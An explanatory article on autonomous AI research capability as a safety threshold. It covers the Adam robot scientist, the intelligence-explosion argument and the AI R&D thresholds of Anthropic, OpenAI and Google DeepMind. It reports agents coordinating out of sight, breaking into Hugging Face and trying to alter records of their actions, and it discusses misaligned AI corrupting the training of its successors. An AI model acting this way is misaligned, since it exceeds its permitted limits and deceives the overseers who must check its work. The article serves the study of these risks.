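# Measuring autonomous research capability as a dangerous capability threshold

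## What it means for AI to do research on its own

Autonomous research capability is the ability of an AI system to carry out scientific or technical research without human help. AI companies and governments treat it as a possible danger sign because a system with this ability could speed up the development of AI itself and of weapons. Some companies have defined capability levels at which they would tighten their safeguards. It is hard to tell whether a system has reached such a level, partly because research is a series of different activities, and a system may do some of them very well and others very badly.

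Research is a loop. A researcher chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment, interprets the result, validates it with an independent check, and then decides what to do next, which often means going back with a different hypothesis. Machines took over parts of this loop long before chatbots existed. An early and unusually well-documented case is Adam, a laboratory robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales, which *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) presented as a "robot scientist".

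### Once round the loop with Adam

People chose the question that Adam worked on. Baker's yeast turns nutrients into more yeast through many chemical reactions. Most of these need an enzyme, a protein that makes the reaction go, and one or more genes code for each enzyme. Biologists were confident that yeast makes certain enzymes but did not know which genes were responsible. Ross King's group had Adam look for the genes behind these "orphan" enzymes. The group also gave Adam a database of genes from many species and a model of yeast metabolism to start from. The model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 small molecules and was written as logical statements that a computer can reason with. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments.

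Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material* describes how the software formed its hypotheses. The program listed the reactions that had no gene assigned, kept those whose loss should disrupt growth, looked up genes in other organisms for the enzymes that catalyze them, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encodes a particular enzyme. For 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, the database held a single gene, from the brown rat. The search found three similar yeast genes, YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W.

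Growing yeast does not directly test a claim about a gene, so Adam's software first had to derive a prediction. If YER152C encodes the enzyme, a strain lacking that gene should respond differently from normal yeast when its food contains extra amounts of a chemical from the same part of the lysine pathway. Adam had three such chemicals in stock. For each one, the software laid out a 96-well plate on which both strains grew with and without the chemical, with 24 wells for each combination. It arranged the wells so that their position on the plate could not bias the comparison.

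Robot arms, incubators and liquid handlers then ran the experiments, starting up to about a thousand new ones a day. Plate readers measured how cloudy each culture was to estimate its growth, and took about 6.6 million readings over the whole investigation. A technician restocked supplies and cleared waste. The hardware and software could run for only a few days unattended, so it was also wise to keep a technician nearby for breakdowns.

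The results were hard to interpret because geneticists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, and the remaining differences were slight. Adam's software therefore used a statistical learning method to determine whether two sets of growth curves could be told apart. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed the conventional 5% significance test.

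People did the validation. Growth curves are only indirect evidence about enzymes, so the group purified the proteins from the three lysine-pathway genes and found in test-tube measurements that they drove the reaction. The group also searched the literature on all 20 genes. Two years later, King wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that, as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had yet tried to reproduce the results.

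Adam's new biological findings and the clearest evidence that it could repeatedly go from one result to the next hypothesis come from different experiments. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes results going back into the metabolic model so that the cycle can repeat. But the group demonstrated repeated automatic cycles on a separate exercise, which Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* calls a "rediscovery task". The task was to work out the roles of eight genes in a pathway that biologists already understood, using the series of experiments that would eliminate the wrong hypotheses at the lowest expected cost. King's group had already tried this strategy on a semi-automated forerunner in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). It was competitive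 with human choices, and it cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

The author contributions on Aberystwyth University's page *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* credit the robot, Adam, with "automated experimentation", and people with the idea, the manual experiments and the manuscript. Some critics thought "laboratory assistant" was a better name for it than "scientist". Sparkes and colleagues conceded that such robots do not work independently, but replied that assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide which experiments would test them. Both sides are partly right, because the software did real inference, but within a problem that people had framed tightly enough to make the inference mechanical.

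### One stage, a pipeline, a closed loop

Many earlier programs automated a single stage of research. DENDRAL, from the 1960s, worked out the structures of chemicals from mass-spectrometer readings, and BACON found algebraic laws in data that an experimenter had entered, but neither program ran experiments.

A pipeline takes a topic that someone supplies and carries it through several stages to a finished product. That product can be a complete research paper, which causes much of the confusion about "AI scientists". For example, a program might receive the topic "does this training trick improve image classifiers?" It drafts an idea, writes the code, trains one network with the trick and one without, plots the two accuracies, and produces eight pages with an introduction and references. It then stops, whether or not the trick worked, so the result never shapes a later hypothesis. It also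 doesn't check whether a gain of half a percentage point was more than luck. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways such a manuscript can fall short of a discovery: a weak method as the point of comparison, an invented citation, or a result that someone picked afterwards from many attempts.

A system closes the loop when it uses its results to decide what to do next. Ding and colleagues grade systems from L0 to L5, with L2 for completing one stage alone, L3 for a pipeline and L4 for a closed loop. They treat L5, open-ended research, as an aspiration. They split L4 by what the feedback achieves. In a mechanical loop, the system re-runs or adjusts its work in response to an internal score. In a validated loop, something outside the system, such as a physical measurement, determines whether the hypothesis changes. They placed nine of 24 working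 systems at L4. Seven were mechanical, including the AI Scientist, a 2024 system that takes machine-learning projects from idea to manuscript and automated review. Another was supported only by its developers' claims. Only CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020 that predates research agents built on language models, had outside validation.

That tally is less reliable than the distinction behind it. The sample leans towards computing research and ends in June 2026, and when a second coder graded ten of the systems from their abstracts alone, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level of only half of them. But King made much the same distinction in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), saying that most automated systems optimise something, such as a battery material, and do not test hypotheses. He included Eve, his own successor to Adam, among them.

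"Closed" also has another meaning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies loops by who validates the outcome, and calls a loop closed only if the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. By that standard, Adam never closed the loop on its new findings, because people checked them at the bench. A company that announces a "closed-loop" research system could mean either thing, which makes such claims hard to compare.

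Of all the stages of research, these systems still contribute least to choosing the question. In April 2026 King expected AI to generate research questions and direct research eventually, but did not think this was close. Others have doubted that machines will ever get beyond what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", the steady work inside an accepted framework. Communications of the ACM reported that the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams made this objection to the work on Adam. The objection may matter less for safety than for philosophy, since a lot of research that changes the world is normal science.

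### New, right, and who decides

A result is novel if nobody already knew it and published work did not directly imply it. A claim is valid if the evidence offered for it supports it and it survives independent checking. Neither property guarantees the other, and Adam's 20 hypotheses include some that were not novel and some that were not valid.

One of them was that the yeast gene PNP1 encodes an enzyme called purine-nucleoside phosphorylase. This is right, but biologists already had direct laboratory evidence for it. Adam treated the enzyme as an orphan only because its database was incomplete. King and colleagues counted six such cases (King's later article has seven). They added nothing to biology, but they were a useful test of the method because the software reached correct answers missing from its database.

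The gene BCY1 went the other way. Adam's software proposed that it encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Nobody had suggested this before, and the experiments looked superb: all 11 chemicals that should have affected the growth of the altered strain did so, and if chance alone had been at work, so clear a difference from normal yeast would have turned up less than once in 10,000 tries. The conclusion is probably wrong all the same. Good evidence shows that BCY1 makes part of a protein that regulates other enzymes, and losing a regulator could disturb growth in just this way. Adam's model of metabolism contained no regulation, so the software had no means of considering the alternative. (The gene might conceivably do both jobs.)

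A valid research finding must be supported by evidence as well as true. For example, a hypothesis about the gene MEU1 was correct, as the literature confirmed, but the growth data did not distinguish the effect from chance, so that experiment alone did not justify believing it.

Novelty is often a matter of degree. Aberystwyth University's *YER152C* (2008) notes that in February 2008 the yeast databases listed the function of YER152C, the least understood of the three lysine-pathway genes, as unknown. The same entries noted that its protein resembles two known aminotransferases, the family that includes 2-aminoadipate transaminase, so a biologist could have guessed its function. Nobody had published and tested that specific guess, which seems enough to call the finding new, though not surprising. King and colleagues faced a broader version of this objection, that everything Adam found was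 implicit in how they had set up the problem. They replied that the knowledge was modest but not trivial.

The verifier is whatever decides that a result is correct. It can be a program that checks proofs, a laboratory test, a scoring program or a human reviewer, and a pass from some of these is much stronger evidence than a pass from others. BCY1 easily passed Adam's own statistical test but failed when people checked it against the literature. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" more strictly than most, only for checkers with a guarantee of soundness, and call the rest "judges". Novelty needs a separate check, which is often missing. Only nine of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues coded had a reported method for establishing that their output was new.

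### What a capability threshold asks

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, stated in advance, at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model. The wording varies from company to company. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its score describes one model under one set of conditions, whereas a threshold describes what a model could bring about in the world, so someone has to argue whether a given score means the model has reached the threshold. For example, Adam was slightly more accurate than its forerunner on the rediscovery task, but that result alone could not have shown whether the robot would find gene functions that biologists had missed.

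A threshold concerns what an AI system *can* do, so a record of discoveries can't replace tests. A system with very narrow abilities can still make a real discovery. Adam made several, but as Rozanski, Bragaglia and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automating the Development of Metabolic Network Models*, its way of proposing hypotheses worked only for orphan enzymes, it could design only one type of experiment, and it had no general ability to revise its model. A discovery may also have involved a lot of human help and many failed attempts, which readers can't judge unless the people involved disclose both, as King's group largely did.

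A lack of research results is also weak evidence that a system cannot do research, because it may not have been given a laboratory, a week of computing time or suitable tools. Elicitation is the effort people put into drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, further training and computing budget. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For a safety threshold, underestimating capability is the dangerous error, since a later user may try harder than the tester did.

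Contamination causes an error in the opposite direction. The answer to a test is present in the model's training data or in the environment where it works, so a good score may reflect recall. This was easy to check for with Adam, because its knowledge was a set of explicit statements that the researchers had written or imported and could inspect. A language model has absorbed a large part of the published literature, in a form that nobody can read through. Asking such a model today which yeast genes encode 2-aminoadipate transaminase would reveal very little about its ability to work out the answer, because the 2024 version of NCBI's public gene record for YER152C is titled *2-aminoadipate transaminase*.

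## Why automated research is treated as a danger: the arguments

The best-known argument for treating research ability as a danger sign concerns AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Almost all of this work happens on computers, and AI companies already delegate much of it to their own models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Today's version of the argument requires only that the machine be good at AI R&D. Many people call the process "recursive self-improvement", but METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, noted that they use the phrase for anything from the slightest feedback to full autonomy.

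### The argument step by step

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a recent and unusually full version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They start by estimating how much research labour AI could supply. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). Models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each, so 10 trillion tokens is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would put all its computing power into research. Even with these caveats, the figure is far larger than OpenAI's human research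 staff, which numbers in the thousands at most.

This workforce would then improve AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better model for the next round of research almost at once, so progress would speed up.

As a result, other dangerous abilities would arrive sooner, but the safeguards against them might not. In computer security, AI could speed up both attack and defence. In biology, it could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues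 accept, so this step of the argument is stronger in some fields than in others.

Finally, people lose the ability to check the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human review already became a bottleneck once the company's Claude models were writing most of its code. People who no longer do the research may also lose the expertise to judge it. A misaligned system, with aims its developers did not intend, could then tamper with the training of its successors. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Those agents were not building successors, but the incident makes it harder to assume that AI systems will stay within the limits their developers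 set.

Chan and colleagues also worry that a company or state whose AI improved much faster than everyone else's could escape the checks that normally restrain its power.

### Research in weapons and other sensitive fields

A system that can carry out research in virology, chemistry or computer security could help someone make a weapon even if AI never improved again. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, warns of biological and chemical agents that no human has ever thought of. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in 2026 that available models can design working viral genomes, and that they do significantly better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. Neither ability is enough to produce a weapon, because someone still has to do the physical work.

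The two arguments call for different safeguards. With weapons, the concern is usually misuse by outsiders, and a company can refuse to serve them or keep certain abilities out of its public model. These measures don't address AI R&D, where the heaviest user is the company itself and the risk can build up before any public release. But the arguments are connected, since faster AI R&D would make models good at weapons research sooner.

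### The feedback model

Whether automated AI R&D would keep accelerating depends largely on r, the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers usually measure software capability as efficiency, so capability has doubled if a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power.

Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times the effort of the last, so the doubled workforce finishes it in 71% of the time and progress accelerates. If r is one half, each doubling takes four times the effort, so the doubled workforce needs twice as long and progress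 slows.

Chan and colleagues write the model as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software quality and E is research labour. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. λ describes how well the efforts of people working at the same time add up. With full automation E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A varies with A^(λ−β). It rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r, or λ/β, is above 1.

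From historical data they take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The value for λ is oddly high. Economists normally assume that it is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the same method gives about 23 months for the tenfold speedup. That is still very fast, but the difference of about six months comes from a quantity that nobody has measured well.

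*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) supplied those inputs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives another estimate, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest.

| Type of progress | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
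| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli, citing earlier work |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Davidson and Houlden drew heavily on an earlier study.

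The data behind these estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, but a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models largely from work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some gains that look like better software may have depended on it, which would make r look too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low.

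It is also unclear what r should measure. Most estimates use the efficiency of training, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of running AI models, so Tadepalli used that instead. The model also assumes that more researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

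Tadepalli therefore splits progress into efficiency, which gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, and capability, which increases the share of research tasks that AI can do. Acceleration lasts only if the returns on both are above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more useful finding is that efficiency is probably the limiting factor, and published estimates of how fast it is improving differ by up to a factor of ten.

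Since r describes what happens after AI takes over the research, it does not show whether the feedback is already strong enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, addressed that question using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the index raised AI R&D productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimated that the actual gain per point had been 9% since coding agents appeared. But they thought the gain was rising, so an average over that period is a poor guide to the newest models.

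### How the slowest step limits the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. The whole has become about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster,

speedup = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

If AI instantly did 80% of the work in a 100-day project, people would still need 20 days for the rest, so the project would be only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

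The formula is reliable only if the remaining work stays the same, and automation tends to change it, sometimes by adding more. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, and all of it needed review. If the 20 days of human work in the example became 40, the project would be only about twice as fast as before.

Reorganising the work can also increase the speedup. If experiments become easy to run, a team can run ten of them and spend less time working out which is most promising. Tadepalli's model allows for such substitution between tasks. Without substitution, leaving 20% of tasks to people limits the speedup to a factor of five, as in Amdahl's law. With the amount of substitution in Tadepalli's main estimate, the limit is about 60. That figure assumes unlimited AI labour, and the evidence on substitution is weak, but the gap is a good reason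 not to treat Amdahl's law as a firm limit.

The share of work left to people also shrinks over time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. One doubling would cut the human share from 20% to 8% and raise the simple formula's limit from 5 to 12.5. The time horizons METR measures had been doubling about every four months since 2023.

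Some of what AI does is work that nobody would have done otherwise, which the formula does not cover. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of such extra work, so the fixes did not shorten an existing project by four years.

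### What might stop the acceleration

A shortage of computing power for experiments is probably the most serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Millions of automated researchers would have plenty of ideas, but they would have to share the chips needed to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. Their answers ranged from not at all to fairly easily, depending on whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

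Ho and Whitfill also tried a middle case, in which extra labour still helps but computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of research inputs. This divides every estimate of r by three, so even the highest in the table falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

The reply is that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might learn to do it better. Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test that would give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Until someone runs this test at a relevant scale, both sides are relying on indirect evidence.

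Time also limits AI R&D. It involves few physical trials, but a large training run can take three months or more. Forethought calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time", and proves that capability cannot grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. This makes it hard to accept Goldstein's prediction that innovation will take "literally seconds". But progress can be dangerously fast without being that fast, and companies can keep improving a model after its main training run. Slow trials matter much more in medicine, since no amount of intelligence can reveal today what a drug does over decades of use.

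Diminishing returns are already part of r, so they are not a further objection if r is above 1. Eventually they will bring r below 1, because some gains are available only once. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and worked out how to balance model size against the amount of data. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before r falls below 1.

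The last objection is that AI has poor research judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that its models are much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals, and that choosing goals may matter most. It replies that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible for the past few years, though Anthropic is describing its own product. The reply also leaves out part of the problem. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into checking whether an idea worked and deciding which ideas are worth checking, and better verifiers would help only with the checking.

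### How much automation is enough

None of this requires research to be fully automated. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always need a person, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share of such tasks shrinks fast enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, but that figure assumes there are no bottlenecks. The article treats bottlenecks as important and suggests that sufficiently fast automation could offset them.

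Davidson's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025) also sets the danger line well short of full automation, at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every year, it would now halve every four months, falling to an eighth in a year. Davidson thought tripling the pace would probably mean automating more than 75% of AI R&D tasks. That fits the bottleneck formula if AI does those tasks about nine times faster.

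Davidson proposed two warning signs that should come earlier:

- **A doubled pace.** The company makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 rate, within 18 months, and AI is plausibly the reason. Staff surveys and randomised trials would help to establish the cause.
- **Enough autonomous work.** AI passes a test made up of, say, ten AI R&D tasks. The test has to be easy enough that a system which fails it could not plausibly triple the pace of progress.

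A company that saw either sign would pause development unless it had strong protections. These include security that could stop a state from stealing the model, monitoring that could stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and an outside body to approve the most important decisions.

The first sign could come late because an 18-month average responds slowly to sudden change. The problem is worse in the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), where the feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible and need not do so at a particular level of capability. The second sign is meant to cover sudden changes, but it is already out of date. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI R&D tasks that take experts hours or days, so a test of basic tasks would no longer rule out much. Davidson expected companies to replace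 it with harder tests, but these give less reassurance because a model could fail them and still speed up a great deal of ordinary work.

Automated execution under human direction therefore seems enough to create several of the dangers. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set the research directions and judge the results, yet a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Such a company could gain power quickly and produce far more than its staff could check. Davidson also thought AI could begin to corrupt the development of its successors well before it greatly sped up progress. Human direction is still valuable because the people in charge can slow down or stop, provided they notice the problem and competition does not push them on. It offers no protection against weapons if the person directing the research wants the weapon.

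### AI R&D as a stand-in for other fields

A test of AI R&D capability might also give early warning of dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and other fields, for two reasons. First, Anthropic expects that systems capable of automating AI R&D would have skills that transfer to other sciences, and many fields do involve forming hypotheses, writing analysis code and interpreting results. Second, a system that is good at AI R&D can help build a successor that is better at everything else.

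AI R&D is unusually easy to automate. Chan and colleagues expect it to be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know it well and have a strong commercial reason to speed it up. An agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether it got faster. Feedback in biology is often slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI R&D benchmarks, from "broad" ones, which matter across the economy, and consider the possibility that only the narrow ones accelerate.

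A high score in AI R&D is a good reason to test other fields soon, but it does not show that a model can already do research in them. A low score is even less informative about them. Models outperformed virologists on laboratory questions before anyone had fully automated AI R&D, so a developer that waited for the AI R&D result before testing biology would have been too late.

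## How companies and governments word the threshold

Published thresholds for automated AI R&D measure either labour or pace. Labour is how much of the researchers' work AI can do. Pace is how much faster AI is improving than it did in an earlier period or than it would without AI's help. A company can score high on labour and low on pace, for example if AI does most of the research work but a shortage of chips delays experiments. A usable threshold also needs a baseline, someone to decide whether AI has reached the threshold, and a consequence if it has.

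### Anthropic's changing test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has included an AI R&D threshold since October 2024. In March 2025, the company split that threshold into two levels. Anthropic (2026) describes the lower level as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which is progress expressed as the extra computing power that would have produced it.

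The entry-level test was hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would like. The test could also miss a model that sped up every researcher a great deal but could not do the whole of any junior researcher's job.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the test and created a category called "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI R&D, which it considers easier to assess. A model would reach the threshold if it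 could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

Some readers took this to mean doubling the pace of AI progress, and others doubling the productivity of researchers. In the middle case that Ho and Whitfill considered, computing power accounts for two-thirds of the effect of research inputs, so doubling researchers' productivity would raise the pace of progress by only about 26%.

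Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, settled on progress and added a separate test of labour. Either is enough to meet the threshold:

- **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be one that could lead to even greater acceleration.

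Doubling the pace means squaring the yearly improvement, not multiplying it by two. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make two years' worth of gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on Anthropic's website in early December. It makes the acceleration test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best pace Anthropic has sustained without significant AI help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it could.

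Anthropic made the change to exclude a company whose overall pace is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That choice is defensible, but a company that depends on AI for half its progress may already be unable to check the AI's work properly, even if the pace has stopped rising.

### What Anthropic does at the threshold

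Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's periodic risk reports and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

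The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold. It will fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will examine its models for hidden or harmful tendencies and publish what it finds with at least one outside review. It also planned to become better at breaking its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October 2026 with an automated system tested on its biological weapons filters.

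Anthropic also has a more demanding list of what it thinks every leading developer should do. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a major state could not use or steal the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably take security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The developer's controls should also bind its own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor or when all its relevant competitors already have strong protections.

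Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy went further, tying each capability level to required protections and committing the company to pausing if it lacked them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company can still stop voluntarily. It paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

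### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. This threshold measures labour, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much such an assistant would contribute.

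OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI R&D, and it has two signs. The early sign is a research agent better than human scientists. The late sign is completing a generation of improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

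When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires stronger security for it, and regards this level mainly as a deadline for preparing for Critical. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The halt may be short, because OpenAI specifies the safeguards that end it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework, so these levels may not last.

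The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the late sign comes much too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure holds if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the pace equals 35 months of ordinary progress. If it means three, the figure is 15 months, and the essay rightly criticizes OpenAI for not specifying the number. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety documentation that no outside evaluator had tested. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This would be easier to check, but a company's progress might reach a dangerous speed well before that point.

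The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets one level for the pace of AI progress and another for the replacement of labour. AI reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level, for which the framework recommends tighter security, when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable overall cost. An AI workforce four times as expensive as the staff it replaced would satisfy Anthropic's replacement test but probably not Google DeepMind's.

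### Research ability in the weapons thresholds

Some thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also depend on research ability. These are the higher levels, which concern new weapons that someone would first have to invent. The lower levels don't depend on it because they concern helping people with basic training make weapons that already exist.

In February 2026 Anthropic defined its higher level as significant help for a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert support in producing weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In May it changed the test to whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work, from design through testing to deployment, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. Anthropic also lowered the level of harm from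 far beyond COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

The new wording is closer to a test of research ability, because a model would have to supply the judgement of a rare expert, not just information. At this level, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to more uses.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biology and chemistry if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. The second condition is the closest any of these texts comes to naming a closed research loop as the danger. As with self-improvement, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

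### The thresholds on one scale

The AI R&D thresholds can be compared roughly by the acceleration factor each requires, which here means the pace of progress divided by the baseline pace.

| Threshold | Factor | Baseline | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
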